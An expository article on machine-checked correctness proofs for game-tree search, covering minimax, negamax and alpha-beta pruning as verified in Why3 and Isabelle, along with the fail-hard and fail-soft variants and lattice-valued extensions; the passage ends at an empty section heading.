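# Formal verification of game-playing search algorithms

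## What a game search computes and what it means to prove it correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a precise description of its task. Programs for chess, draughts or Othello use game-playing search algorithms to look ahead. These algorithms try out the legal moves, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, and choose a move by comparing the positions reached at the end of these sequences. Programmers have used them since the 1950s. The basic ones are short, often under twenty lines, and several now have machine-checked proofs.

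*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) divides a chess program into a part that represents the board and generates legal moves, a part that searches, and a part that evaluates positions. A proof about a search algorithm usually covers only the search and takes the other two parts as given.

### Game trees and their values

A game tree represents every possible line of play from a given position. The root is that position, each branch is a legal move, and every other node is the position reached by the moves leading to it. A node with no branches below it is a leaf. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) define a node as a record containing a number that evaluates the position, the player to move, and an ordered list of child nodes. They assume that no line of play loops forever, since the repetition rules of chess and draughts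 prevent it.

One player, the maximiser, wants the final number to be high, and the opponent, the minimiser, wants it low. The minimax value of a node is the number the game will reach from there if both play as well as possible:

```
minimax(u) = eval(u)                               if u has no children
minimax(u) = max { minimax(v) : v a child of u }   if the maximiser moves at u
minimax(u) = min { minimax(v) : v a child of u }   if the minimiser moves at u
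```

A node's value is defined recursively from the values of its children, down to the leaves.

In a small example tree, the maximiser moves at the root and can go to A or B. At A the minimiser chooses between leaves worth 3 and 5, and at B between leaves worth 2 and 1. The minimiser would pick 3 at A and 1 at B, so minimax(A) = 3, minimax(B) = 1, and the root is worth the larger value, 3. The leaf worth 5 would be best for the maximiser, but a sensible minimiser would not choose it.

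Written as a program, minimax has two nearly identical halves, one for each player. Programmers usually fold them into a single function, negamax, which gives each value from the point of view of the player to move and flips the sign between levels. With color(u) equal to 1 when the maximiser moves at u and −1 when the minimiser does, the definition is:

```
negamax(u) = color(u) · eval(u)                    if u has no children
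negamax(u) = max { −negamax(v) : v a child of u }  otherwise
```

On the small tree, A gets max(−3, −5) = −3, B gets max(−2, −1) = −1, and the root gets max(3, 1) = 3 as before. The shorter definition is correct only if the players strictly alternate, whereas minimax also works when one player moves twice in a row. In Othello, a player without a legal move has to pass, so a negamax program for Othello must count the pass as a move.

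### Where the looking ahead stops

An average chess position offers about 35 moves, and no program can follow them all to the end of the game. A depth-limited search therefore stops after a set number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and uses an evaluation function to assign a number to each position it reaches at that depth. The simplest evaluation function, as Marsland describes it, counts the material on each side; better ones add factors such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The search treats the positions at the depth limit as leaves and computes the exact minimax value of the truncated tree. How well that value reflects the real game depends on the evaluation function and the depth.

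The minimax value of a depth-limited tree can differ greatly from the true value of the position. Marsland gives a chess position in which Black must lose the queen but can delay the loss by pushing four pawns, one after another, into the path of the attacking bishop. Each push and each capture takes a ply, so a search eight plies deep may end just after the fourth capture, with four pawns gone and the queen still on the board. The search then scores the line as if giving up the pawns had saved the queen. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. It can happen without any bug in the search, which returns the exact minimax value of the tree it was given and could be proved correct without trouble.

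### Skipping branches with alpha-beta

Plain minimax visits every leaf. Alpha-beta pruning computes the same value at the root but skips branches that cannot change it. On the small tree, once the program has finished with A, the maximiser is sure of at least 3. At B the program looks at the leaf worth 2, so the minimiser can keep B to 2 or less whatever the other leaf is worth. The maximiser will therefore never prefer B to A, and the program skips the last leaf, which is called a cutoff. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha-Beta* article gives a chess example in which one reply to a move already wins a rook, so there is no need to check whether another wins the queen.

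The program carries two numbers to decide when it may stop. Alpha is the value the maximiser can already be sure of elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the value to which the minimiser can already hold the maximiser. The pair (alpha, beta) is the search window. In negamax form, where the two bounds swap places and change sign at every level, the routine looks like this:

```
search(u, α, β):
    if u has no children: return color(u) · eval(u)
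    value := −∞
    for each child v of u:
        value := max(value, −search(v, −β, −α))
        α := max(α, value)
        if α ≥ β: leave the loop
    return value
```

The first call uses the window (−∞, ∞). A returns −3, which raises alpha at the root to 3, so the program searches B with the window (−∞, −3). The first leaf of B yields −2, which is above −3, so the loop ends.

The search returns 2 for B (after the change of sign), although B's true value is 1. The root's value is still correct, because the root takes the larger of 3 and 2. So the routine does not always compute minimax values inside the tree. It has to be exact only when the true value lies inside the window, and otherwise a bound on the correct side is enough. The two standard variants differ in which bound they return. For B, fail-hard returns 3 and fail-soft returns 2.

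How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order of the moves. With B first, the program would see 2 and then 1, learn only that the maximiser is sure of 1, and then have to look at both leaves of A, four leaves in all instead of three. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, in the standard analysis of the algorithm from 1975, proved how few leaves suffice when the best move always comes first. In a tree with b moves at every node and a depth of d plies, the number is

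```
b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1
```

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. (The Chess Programming Wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin, in 1961.) For b = 35 and d = 4 this gives 2,449 leaves, against 35⁴ = 1,500,625 for plain minimax.

The two terms count the leaves needed for the two halves of a proof that the root is worth exactly 3. One half shows that the maximiser can get at least 3, which requires one good move for the maximiser at each turn and every possible reply. On the small tree, that means A with both its leaves. The other half shows that the minimiser can hold the result to 3, which requires every move of the maximiser and one good reply to each. On the small tree, those replies lead to the leaf 3 at A and the leaf 2 at B. Only one player's moves branch in each half, so the exponent is about half the depth. Both halves include the leaf that the two sides reach with their best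 play, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice. With b = 2 and d = 2, the formula gives 3, the number of leaves the program looked at above.

Real games do not have the same number of moves in every position, so the formula is only a benchmark. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. When a cutoff occurred at a deeply searched position, the first move tried produced it more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Near the leaves, where most of the tree lies, the rate fell to roughly 90 per cent, and to 75 per cent for the Othello program.

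Most serious programs also keep a transposition table, which stores results for positions already searched, because different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position. In the chess trees that Plaat and colleagues studied, recognising these repeats cut the minimal tree at nine plies to about a quarter of its size. The table also makes a correct result harder to define, since a stored number may come from a search with a different depth and window.

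### Specifications and proofs

To prove a program correct one needs a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. For alpha-beta the obvious choice is that a call with the widest possible window returns the value of the tree:

```
search(u, −∞, ∞) = negamax(u)
```

*Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified* (Nipkow, 2024) states overall correctness as an equation of this kind. The left-hand side is the fast program, and the right-hand side is the slow definition, which a reader can check against the rules of the game by eye.

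A routine's specification consists of a precondition, which must hold when the call begins, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. Wesselink and colleagues, who worked in the verification language Dafny, require on entry that alpha is less than beta and that the players alternate. The caller must establish the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition. A recursive routine calls itself, so the proof must show that every call it makes on a child meets the precondition.

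Proving a loop correct also requires a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For plain negamax, without alpha and beta, a suitable invariant is that after i children the variable *value* equals the largest of −negamax(v) over those i children. This holds before the first pass because *value* starts at −∞, the maximum over no children. Each pass takes one more child into account, and after the last child the invariant matches the definition of negamax. With pruning, the invariant is harder to formulate because some children have returned bounds instead of exact values, and finding one that allows for this is much of the work.

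Induction extends a proof from small trees to all finite trees. One proves the claim for leaves, then proves it for an arbitrary node, assuming it holds for each child. Since every finite tree is built from leaves in this way, the claim holds for every finite tree. For example, induction can prove that the two definitions above are related by negamax(u) = color(u) · minimax(u).

- At a leaf both sides are color(u) · eval(u).
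- If the maximiser moves at u, the minimiser moves at every child v, so by assumption −negamax(v) = minimax(v). The largest of these is minimax(u).
- If the minimiser moves at u, the maximiser moves at every child, so −negamax(v) = −minimax(v). The largest of the negated values is the negative of the smallest value, which is −minimax(u).

The proof uses the alternation of players in both of the last two cases, which is why the precondition is necessary. It also uses the facts that negating a number twice leaves it unchanged and that negating a minimum gives the maximum of the negated numbers. Nipkow found that the one-function versions of alpha-beta work for any ordered set of values in which negation obeys these two laws.

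Two kinds of tool check arguments like this by machine. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, which Nipkow used, a person builds the proof and a small kernel checks every inference. With an automated program verifier such as Dafny or Why3, the programmer adds preconditions, postconditions and invariants to the code, and the tool turns these annotations into logical claims and passes them to automatic provers. This is often much less work, but when a prover fails, the user can't tell whether the claim is false or just too hard to prove. Wesselink and colleagues had provers time out and run out of memory until they split their argument into separate lemmas.

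A proof in either a proof assistant or Dafny applies to the running program only if the specification, checker, compiler and hardware are all correct. These make up the proof's trusted base. A proof assistant keeps the checker small, whereas Dafny relies on automatic provers that are large programs. For game search, the specification deserves the most suspicion because it takes the list of children and the evaluation as given. If the move generator omits en passant captures, the theorem about the search still holds, but for a version of chess without en passant.

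### Why not simply test?

A proof by induction covers every tree, whereas testing covers only the examples the tester runs. With two moves at each of two levels and leaf values from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible trees, and a computer can try them all. With three moves at each of three levels, there are 27 leaves and 10²⁷ possible trees, which is too many to test.

Suppose a programmer writes the routine above in Java and uses the lowest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, for −∞. Java's integers wrap round at the ends of their range, so negating this number gives the same number. The call on A therefore receives the lowest integer as its upper bound, and the loop stops after A's first leaf. On the small tree the program still returns 3, because A's first leaf happens to be the right one. If the two leaves are swapped, it returns 5. A verifier that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would reject the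 call on A because its alpha is greater than its beta. A proof about ideal integers, which never wrap round, would miss the bug. Wesselink and colleagues avoid the problem by using integers whose range is symmetrical about zero, and Dafny checks that no variable leaves that range.

Testing would probably catch this particular mistake too. Plain minimax gives the right answer for any tree small enough to search in full, so a tester can generate random trees and compare the results. This takes little effort and is effective, and Wesselink and colleagues tested Python versions of their algorithms on random input as well as proving the Dafny versions correct. A test also runs the compiled program on real hardware, which the proof only assumes to work. But errors in search algorithms are unusually hard to notice. In the small tree, B could have returned any number up to 3 without changing the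 value at the root. Comparing values at inner nodes doesn't help, because a correct alpha-beta search routinely returns values there that differ from the minimax values. A mistake shows at the root only when the faulty branch happens to decide the outcome, and Wesselink and colleagues describe such errors as "hard to detect by testing alone".

### Correct, finished and fast

The equation between *search* and *negamax* expresses functional correctness, meaning that the program returns the specified result. Termination, meaning that it returns at all, is a separate property. The termination proof is short for a finite tree, since every recursive call goes to a smaller tree and this cannot continue forever. *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a development for Why3, uses the annotation "variant { g }" to declare that the game tree g shrinks with each call. The harder part is modelling the game as a finite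 tree. A model of chess as a set of board positions, with no memory of earlier ones, would allow kings to shuffle back and forth forever, so it would need a depth limit or a repetition rule before termination could be proved.

Running time is a third matter, which functional correctness does not address. Plain minimax satisfies the specification of alpha-beta, and so does a version of alpha-beta that prunes far too little. Marsland recounts that some older versions kept only the alpha bound and repeatedly reset beta to infinity. They returned the right answers, so they could have been proved functionally correct, but they missed the "deep" cutoffs that depend on a bound from several levels further up. Knuth and Moore's formulation corrected this flaw. Nipkow limits his summary to functional correctness and omits quantitative results, although he also proved that fail-hard and fail-soft search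 the same part of the tree.

Game search is a convenient test for verification because its specification is much simpler than the programs people want to run. The Why3 development defines a game tree as a position with a list of smaller game trees, and its specification is a few lines of recursive code that evaluate the whole tree. Few practical programs have a specification so easy to read. The fast versions are easy to get wrong. A programmer can forget to swap the bounds, classify a result against the current alpha instead of the original one, or use a stored value outside the conditions that made it valid. Knuth and Moore rewrote their recursive procedure as a loop and found it "surprisingly simple, but not as easy to prove correct". The recursive form is small enough to teach. Filliâtre's summer-school course, *The Why and How of Deductive Program Verification* (2026), devotes one lecture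 to a program that plays a game such as Othello, choosing its moves by a verified alpha-beta search.

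## A short proof of alpha-beta in Why3

The search in that lecture comes from *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a Why3 module of fewer than sixty lines. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre, a Why3 developer at the French research agency CNRS, wrote the module and took the algorithm from Knuth and Moore's 1975 paper.

Why3 began in 2001 as an intermediate language for verifying C and Java programs (Filliâtre, 2017, *Why3*), and it now has its own programming language. A function's precondition and postcondition form its contract. Why3 derives logical claims, called verification conditions, from the code and the contracts. If automatic provers such as Z3, CVC5 and Alt-Ergo prove all of these conditions, every function meets its contract. Where one function calls another, Why3 relies only on the contract of the function called. A recursive function may rely on its own contract in the same way, provided each recursive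 call is on something smaller, and this is how the proof uses induction.

### The specification and the program

The specification is negamax, with the maximum over a list of moves written out as a second function:

```
eval(g) = eval_position(p)           if g is a position p with no moves
eval(g) = eval_list(children of g)   otherwise

eval_list(empty list)   = −inf
eval_list(g, then rest) = max(−eval(g), eval_list(rest))
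```

Here *inf* is some positive whole number, and every position has a value from −inf to inf. The program also consists of two functions, one for a node and one for a list of moves. With the names shortened, it looks like this:

```
search(g, a, b):
    if g has no moves: return eval_position(g)
    return search_list(children of g, a, b)

search_list(list, a, b):
    if list is empty: return a
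    g  := first game in list
    a' := max(a, −search(g, −b, −a))
    if a' ≥ b: return a'
    return search_list(rest of list, a', b)

alpha_beta(g):
    return search(g, −inf, inf)
```

The program has no loop because *search_list* calls itself on the rest of the list, so the contract of *search_list* takes the place of a loop invariant. For values outside the window, the program mixes the two standard variants, fail-hard and fail-soft. An inner node never returns less than a, as in fail-hard, but a cutoff returns the number that caused it and a leaf returns its own value, as in fail-soft.

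### Why the obvious claim is not enough

The goal is to prove that alpha_beta(g) = eval(g) for every game tree g. People who set out to verify alpha-beta tend to start from this equation. In *How to reason formally about optimisation in games?* (Moiloa, 2025), a thread on a forum for the proof assistant Lean, the questioner struggles to state the algorithm's correctness precisely. A reply suggests defining the optimal value by plain minimax and showing that both algorithms return the same value on the same tree.

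That is the right theorem, but a direct induction on it gets stuck. The induction step may assume the equation for smaller trees, but only for calls with the window (−inf, inf). On the small tree from the introduction, the program searches B with the window (−inf, −3), and the assumption does not cover that call. The natural repair is to claim the equation for every window:

```
search(g, a, b) = eval(g)   whenever a < b
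```

This applies to the call on B but is false there. The minimiser moves at B, and the leaves are worth −2 and −1 to the minimiser, so eval(B) = −1, but the search stops after the first leaf and returns −2.

The induction needs a claim that is true of every call in the tree and still gives the equation at the root. Knuth and Moore found one by distinguishing three cases. Filliâtre's contract for *search* has the precondition −inf ≤ a < b ≤ inf, and the result v must satisfy:

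```
if eval(g) < a:         v ≤ a
if a ≤ eval(g) ≤ b:     v = eval(g)
if eval(g) > b:         v ≥ b
```

If the true value lies below the window, the result may be any number up to a. If it lies inside the window, the result must be exact, and if it lies above, the result may be any number from b upwards. B is in the last case, since −1 is greater than −3, and the returned −2 is allowed because it is at least −3.

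Knuth and Moore's relation, as Nipkow reproduces it, differs slightly from the Why3 contract at the bounds. For instance, if the true value is exactly b, the relation requires only a result of at least b, while the contract requires b itself.

The caller has to reason from the result back to the unknown true value. A result strictly between a and b is exact, a result of a or less means the true value is at most a, and a result of b or more means it is at least b. *Best-First and Depth-First Minimax Search in Practice* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2015) and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) present the relation in this direction, but they treat the returned number itself as the bound. Under the weaker Why3 contract, if the search of B had returned 0, the caller could conclude only that eval(B) is greater than −3. Concluding that eval(B) ≥ 0 requires a stronger relation due to John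 Fishburn.

### One step of the induction

The contract for *search_list* has the same precondition. Its result v must be at least a, and:

```
if eval_list(list) ≤ b:   v = max(a, eval_list(list))
if eval_list(list) > b:   v ≥ b
```

For an empty list this is immediate, since the function returns a and max(a, −inf) = a.

Now take a list that begins with the move g. Let t = −eval(g), the true value of that move to the player choosing it, and let w = −search(g, −b, −a), the value that the program obtains for it. The induction assumes that the call on g meets its contract. Changing the signs in that contract turns its three cases into statements about t and w:

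| True value of the move | Value obtained | New bound a' = max(a, w) |
|---|---|---|
| t < a | w ≤ a | a |
| a ≤ t ≤ b | w = t | t |
| t > b | w ≥ b | at least b |

In the first two rows a' equals max(a, t), which is what plain minimax would have given. The inexact w in the first row does not affect a', because the maximum discards it. This happens to B at the root of the small tree, where a is 3, the true value t is 1 and the program obtains w = 2, so the new bound is 3 with either value.

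If a' ≥ b, the program stops and returns a'. If t > b, the value of the whole list is also above b, so any result of at least b is acceptable. Otherwise t and a' both equal b. In that case b is the exact value of the list unless a later move is better, and then a result of b is still acceptable.

If a' < b, only the first two rows of the table are possible, so a' = max(a, t), and the program searches the remaining moves with the window (a', b). Let r be the value of those moves. If r ≤ b, the induction hypothesis for the shorter list gives the result max(a', r), which equals max(a, t, r), as required. If r > b, the hypothesis gives a result of at least b, and the value of the whole list is also above b.

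The contract for *search* then holds because a leaf returns its exact value, which satisfies all three cases, and any other node returns the result of *search_list* on its children. The theorem about *alpha_beta* has a one-line proof. No value can lie outside the window (−inf, inf), so only the middle case remains, and the result equals eval(g). The proof needs the module's assumption that *inf* is positive, since otherwise the opening call would violate −inf < inf.

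### Three planted changes

One way to find out what the contracts can catch is to put mistakes into the program.

The first mistake is to pass the child the window (−a, −b) instead of (−b, −a). Tsan-sheng Hsu warns students to watch the bounds here in his lecture slides, also titled *Alpha-Beta Pruning*. The precondition of the call now requires −a < −b, which means b < a, but the caller has a < b. The verification condition is false for every window, so no prover can establish it. The mistake is also easy to find by testing. On the small tree, the faulty program calls A with the window (inf, −inf), stops after one leaf, does the same at B, and reports −inf at the root.

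If the minus sign in front of *search* is left out, every call still receives a proper window and all the preconditions hold, but the postcondition of *search_list* fails. For a single move to a leaf worth 5 to the player who moves there, the list is worth −5, and the faulty program returns 5. On the small tree it returns 5 instead of 3, as if the minimiser at A chose the leaf that suits the maximiser. The verification conditions of *search* and *alpha_beta* would still be provable, since they rely on the contract of *search_list* and not on its code, so the proof fails in the function that contains the mistake.

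The third change replaces the body of *alpha_beta* with a call to eval(g). The postcondition becomes eval(g) = eval(g), which is trivial to prove, but the program now visits every leaf. The three-case contract wouldn't have prevented this either, because a function that always returns the exact value satisfies all three cases.

A program can also lose part of its pruning and still meet every contract. For example, if it passes each child the window (−inf, −a), dropping b, it loses the deep cutoffs, like the old programs that Marsland described. Nipkow's work found a real example in a much-cited program by John Hughes, which returns the right value but prunes too little.

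Deleting the line "if a' ≥ b: return a'" is the crudest way to switch pruning off, but Why3 would reject the result. The program could then call *search_list* with a window in which a' ≥ b, which violates the function's precondition. A programmer could avoid this by weakening the precondition and adjusting the proof.

Filliâtre tells his students in the first lecture that "a specification must be validated by a human". For alpha-beta, that person would have to notice that the equation omits the algorithm's purpose, which is to visit fewer leaves than minimax. A specification could cover this, for instance with a counter of visited leaves that exists only for the proof. Why3 supports such "ghost" variables, and the same lecture uses them for something else. But the number of leaves visited depends on move order, so a useful bound would need an assumption about that order.

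### What the model leaves open

The module declares a type called *position* without defining it, so the proof holds whether the type stands for an Othello board or a chess position. The module also declares *eval_position* without code, requiring only that the result lie between −inf and inf. It doesn't generate moves, because the search receives a finished tree in which every position has its list of successors.

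This generality hides a requirement that no contract expresses, which is that the evaluation function must give each value from the point of view of the player to move. Suppose a programmer supplies a function that always takes the maximiser's point of view, and the maximiser chooses between two leaves worth 4 and 7. The right answer is 7, but the specification computes max(−4, −7) = −4, and the search returns the same value, consistent with the theorem. The mistake disappears on a tree two plies deep, because the maximiser is to move again at the leaves, so a tester who tried only even depths would never see it. Wesselink and colleagues make the alternation of players an explicit precondition in Dafny, whereas in Why3 it is a convention about how to build the tree.

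Filliâtre has Why3 translate the module into the programming language OCaml, which builds ordinary lists completely before passing them on. A caller who uses the tree type as it stands therefore generates every position down to the depth limit before the search begins, so the cutoffs avoid some evaluations but no move generation.

The theorem also covers only the returned number, but a player needs a move. If the leaves of B are changed to 3 and 1, B is worth 1 and A is still worth 3. The search of B stops at the first leaf and returns −3, which becomes 3 at the root. A program that compares the returned numbers and takes the later of two equal moves will choose B, which is worth only 1, although *alpha_beta* has correctly returned 3. Choosing the first move that reached the maximum avoids the error because, by the table above, w can exceed a only when t does. The module doesn't contain this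 argument and leaves the choice of a move to the surrounding program. In the Othello demonstration, Filliâtre links the verified search with game logic and a user interface that he has not verified.

### On paper and by machine

Mathematicians proved alpha-beta correct long before anyone verified it by machine. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes John McCarthy, who credits Timothy Hart and Michael Levin, and independently Alexander Brudno, with proving it equivalent to minimax. Knuth and Moore later published and proved the three-case relation, which implies the equation at the root. Their paper also gives a leaf count for the best move order, while the Why3 module has no theorem about efficiency.

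The machine check ties the proof more closely to a program. Knuth and Moore reasoned about a procedure on paper, which each programmer then had to copy correctly. Why3 checks the source from which it generates the OCaml code, although the user still has to trust Why3, its provers and the translation. It also checks details that a reader might miss, such as the empty list, values exactly at the edge of the window, the precondition of every call, and termination. Anyone who edits the program can run the check again.

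The range conditions also help rule out the overflow bug described in the introduction. The module uses unbounded integers, but its contracts keep every bound and result between −inf and inf, and the program only negates and compares numbers. These operations cannot overflow on a machine that can represent both inf and −inf.

*LISP PROGRAMS FOR SEARCHING* (1979), a draft textbook chapter from McCarthy's files, contains a slip that a checker would have caught. It gives alpha-beta as a pair of functions and states that a call returns exactly alpha when the true value is alpha or less, and beta when it is beta or more. But the code returns the value of a terminal position unchanged. For a terminal position worth 1 and the window (3, 5), the equation gives 3 and the code gives 1. The final answer is still right, because the calling function treats the two numbers alike. Filliâtre's program also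 returns leaf values unchanged, but his contract allows this because it uses inequalities for values outside the window. The proof would have failed for leaves outside the window if the postcondition had been the draft's equation.

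## Variants of alpha-beta proved in Isabelle

The Why3 module covers one version of alpha-beta, with whole numbers as values. Programmers use several versions, and the literature contains various claims about how they compare. In 2024 Tobias Nipkow of the Technical University of Munich verified a family of these versions in the proof assistant Isabelle. He published the proofs that June as *Alpha-Beta Pruning* (also the title of Filliâtre's module) in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle developments. He explains them in the last chapter of *Functional Data Structures and Algorithms* (Nipkow, 2025), a textbook whose proofs have all been checked in Isabelle.

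His model resembles Filliâtre's, but the specification is plain minimax, with one function for each player, and the values can come from any ordered set with a least and a greatest element. Another difference is that a leaf carries its own value, whereas a node with an empty list of moves has the least value if the maximiser is to move. A stalemate, which is a draw in chess, must therefore be represented as a leaf. If it is represented as a node without moves, minimax and alpha-beta both score it as the worst possible loss, and the theorem that they agree still holds.

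### Fail-hard and fail-soft

At a maximising node, the two standard variants go through the moves like this:

```
hard(moves, a, b):
    for each move t:
        a := max(a, search(t, a, b))
        if a ≥ b: return a
    return a

soft(moves, a, b):
    m := least value
    for each move t:
        m := max(m, search(t, max(m, a), b))
        if m ≥ b: return m
    return m
```

Fail-hard has a single variable, which starts at the lower bound and never falls below it. Fail-soft starts from the least value, keeps track of the best move found so far, and uses the lower bound only to set the window for the next move.

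Suppose the node has two leaves, worth 1 and 2, and the window is (3, 9). The true value is 2. Fail-soft returns 2, but fail-hard returns 3 because neither leaf exceeds the lower bound. With two more leaves, worth 10 and 12, the true value becomes 12. Both variants return 10 without evaluating the last leaf, because 10 is above the upper bound of 9.

Programmers use the term fail-hard in different ways. The code on the Chess Programming Wiki returns the bound at a cutoff, so it would return 9 here. The introduction followed that convention when fail-hard returned 3 for node B; Nipkow's version returns 2. The one-function form of Nipkow's fail-hard is the algorithm Filliâtre verified.

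### Fishburn's relation

John Fishburn proposed fail-soft in the early 1980s. He claimed that it searches the same part of the tree as fail-hard and that its result always bounds the true value. For a result y and a true value x, the second claim is:

```
if y ≤ a:        x ≤ y
if a < y < b:    x = y
if y ≥ b:        x ≥ y
```

Knuth and Moore's relation has the weaker x ≤ a in the first line and x ≥ b in the last. When fail-soft returns 2 for the window (3, 9), Fishburn's relation shows that the true value is at most 2, and Knuth and Moore's shows only that it is at most 3. Nipkow also proved that, if a < b, Fishburn's three lines are equivalent to a single condition:

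```
min(x, b) ≤ y ≤ max(x, a)
```

If the true value lies outside the window, the result must lie somewhere between the true value and the nearer bound. For the window (3, 9), the two relations and the two variants compare as follows:

| Leaves | True value | Results Knuth and Moore allow | Results Fishburn allows | Fail-hard | Fail-soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 3 or less | 2 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
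| 1, 2, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 10, 12 | 12 | 9 or more | 9 to 12 | 10 | 10 |

Fishburn presented his relation as the advantage of fail-soft, seemingly without noticing that fail-hard satisfies it too. The fail-hard results in the table are examples, and Nipkow proved that the relation holds for fail-hard on every tree and every window with a < b.

This follows from Knuth and Moore's theorem. Suppose fail-hard returns y ≤ a at a maximising node with moves. Its variable never falls below a, so y equals a and the two relations are equivalent. If instead y ≥ b, then y is the value the search obtained for the move that caused the cutoff. If that move leads to a leaf, y is the leaf's exact value, so the maximiser can get at least y. If it leads to a minimising node, fail-hard cannot return more than b there, so y equals b and the relations are again equivalent. Filliâtre could therefore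 have proved the stronger relation for his program too.

Both variants satisfy Fishburn's relation, so the relation does not explain why fail-soft is better. Nipkow found a theorem that does. The fail-hard result also satisfies the relation when the fail-soft result replaces the true value x. Fail-soft is therefore always at least as close to the true value as fail-hard, and sometimes closer. In the first row of the table, the true value is 2, fail-soft returns 2 and fail-hard returns 3. The variants can also differ above the window. In a test case from the Isabelle files of *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, the maximiser has one move, after which the minimiser has none, and the window is (−∞, 0). The true value and the fail-soft result are both ∞, while fail-hard returns 0.

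Fail-hard and fail-soft both return the exact value when the window is as wide as possible, so a program gains from fail-soft only when it searches the same position again with a different window. For example, if it returns to the node with leaves 1 and 2 with the window (1, 8), it can use a stored fail-soft result to narrow the window to (1, 2), whereas a fail-hard result allows only (1, 3). Nipkow proved that this narrowing is sound and also reports a verified search that stores its results.

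### Values that cannot be ranked

In card games, a single number can be a poor description of a position. Ginsberg and Jaffray (2002), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Under Partial Orders*, imagine a card drawn at random from a full pack. One move wins if the card is an ace, which has probability 1/13, and another wins if it is a spade, which has probability 1/4. Now suppose the player must also win a second game with the same card, in which the first move again needs an ace but the second needs a heart. No card is both a spade and a heart, so the second move cannot win both games. A program that had replaced each set of winning cards with its probability could not detect this.

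The alternative is to use the sets themselves as values. One set is better for the maximiser than another only if it contains the other, so neither the set of aces nor the set of spades ranks above the other. Union replaces the maximum, and intersection replaces the minimum. This gives the right answer when both players can see the card and only the program cannot, because for any given card the maximiser needs one winning move and the minimiser needs one reply that stops the win.

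Pruning still works. Suppose the maximiser's first option wins with any spade or heart, and the minimiser's first reply to the second option leaves the maximiser winning only with spades. Further replies can only shrink that set, and the first option already wins with every spade, so the program skips them. If the first reply had left the maximiser winning with clubs, the program would have had to continue, because the second option might still add winning cards.

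Sets with these two operations form a distributive lattice. In such a lattice, any two values have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and the operations that give these bounds distribute over each other, as in x ∩ (y ∪ z) = (x ∩ y) ∪ (x ∩ z). Numbers with max and min are another example, and so are pairs of numbers compared component by component. Nipkow suggests such tuples for chess evaluations that keep material and mobility separate. The value at the root then needs careful interpretation, because if two moves have values (3, 1) and (1, 4), their least upper bound is (3, 4), which neither move achieves.

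Richard Bird and John Hughes extended alpha-beta to values of this kind in 1987. They needed a new correctness relation because Knuth and Moore's does not hold for these values. For example, a window may have lower bound {hearts} and upper bound {hearts, spades}, and a maximising node may have a single leaf worth {spades}. Fail-hard alpha-beta then returns {hearts, spades}, the union of the leaf's value and the lower bound. This equals the upper bound, so under Knuth and Moore's relation the true value should contain the upper bound, but the true value is only {spades}.

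Some results fit none of the three cases. If the lower bound is the empty set, the upper bound is {spades} and the only leaf has the value {hearts}, the search returns {hearts}, which is neither above nor below the upper bound. The book gives this example with truth values instead of suits. Its January 2026 version misprints the result as {True}, which would equal the upper bound, but the Isabelle file has the correct result, {False}.

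Bird and Hughes's relation between the result y and the true value x is:

```
a ∪ (x ∩ b) = a ∪ (y ∩ b)
```

If a card is in a, the maximiser can already win with it elsewhere, and if it is outside b, the minimiser can already prevent that win. The relation therefore requires x and y to agree only on the cards in b but not in a. In the example with {hearts} as the lower bound, these are the spades, which both sets contain. If a is empty and b contains every card, x and y must be equal, so the result at the root is correct.

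For numbers, the same formula moves any value outside the window to the nearer bound and then compares. With the window (3, 9), 2 and 3 both become 3, and 10 and 12 both become 9. If a < b, this is equivalent to Knuth and Moore's relation. Nipkow generalised Fishburn's relation in the same way, by writing its single condition with the lattice operations:

```
x ∩ b ⊆ y ⊆ x ∪ a
```

He proved this property for fail-hard, fail-soft and Bird and Hughes's version, which always returns a value between the bounds. The property implies Bird and Hughes's relation, but the converse fails even for numbers. For example, with the window (0, 1), a true value of 1 and a result of 2 satisfy their relation because both become 1 when limited to the window, but they don't satisfy the property because 2 is larger than max(1, 0).

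Bird and Hughes described their values as a Boolean algebra, in which every value has a complement, as a set of cards has the set of all other cards. Nipkow points out that their proof needs only a distributive lattice, which does not require complements. The stated assumption would exclude a range of chess scores, which has no complements, but the theorem holds there too.

Distributivity, on the other hand, is necessary. Ginsberg and Jaffray distinguish shallow pruning, in which the bound comes from the node directly above, from deep pruning, in which it comes from further up. They proved that shallow pruning is valid exactly when the values form a lattice, and deep pruning exactly when the lattice is distributive. For a counterexample they use a game in which only the suit of the card matters and the maximiser may demand that it be one of two suits. Combining two different suits then gives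 the maximiser a certain win, and the minimiser can turn two different suits into a certain loss. Writing ∨ for the maximiser's choice and ∧ for the minimiser's, their tree is:

```
clubs ∨ (diamonds ∧ (hearts ∨ (clubs ∧ loss)))
```

Evaluating the brackets from the innermost outwards gives a loss, then hearts, then a loss, and finally clubs, which means the maximiser wins only if the card is a club. A search with deep pruning skips the innermost "loss" because the "clubs" beside it equals the value already available at the root. The brackets then give clubs, a certain win, diamonds, and finally, wrongly, a certain win at the root.

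Ginsberg and Jaffray used the method in a bridge program that solved endings of up to 32 cards exactly, usually in a few seconds. An earlier program, on a slower computer, had taken 571 seconds on average to find approximate answers for 13 cards. Ginsberg and Jaffray did not spell out a complete algorithm and prove it correct. Junkang Li and colleagues did so in 2022, adding fail-soft and stored results. They used Bird and Hughes's relation without knowing of Bird and Hughes's work, which Ginsberg and Jaffray had not known of either. According to Nipkow, Bird and Hughes seem to have been unaware of Knuth and Moore.

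### Turning one player's value into the other's

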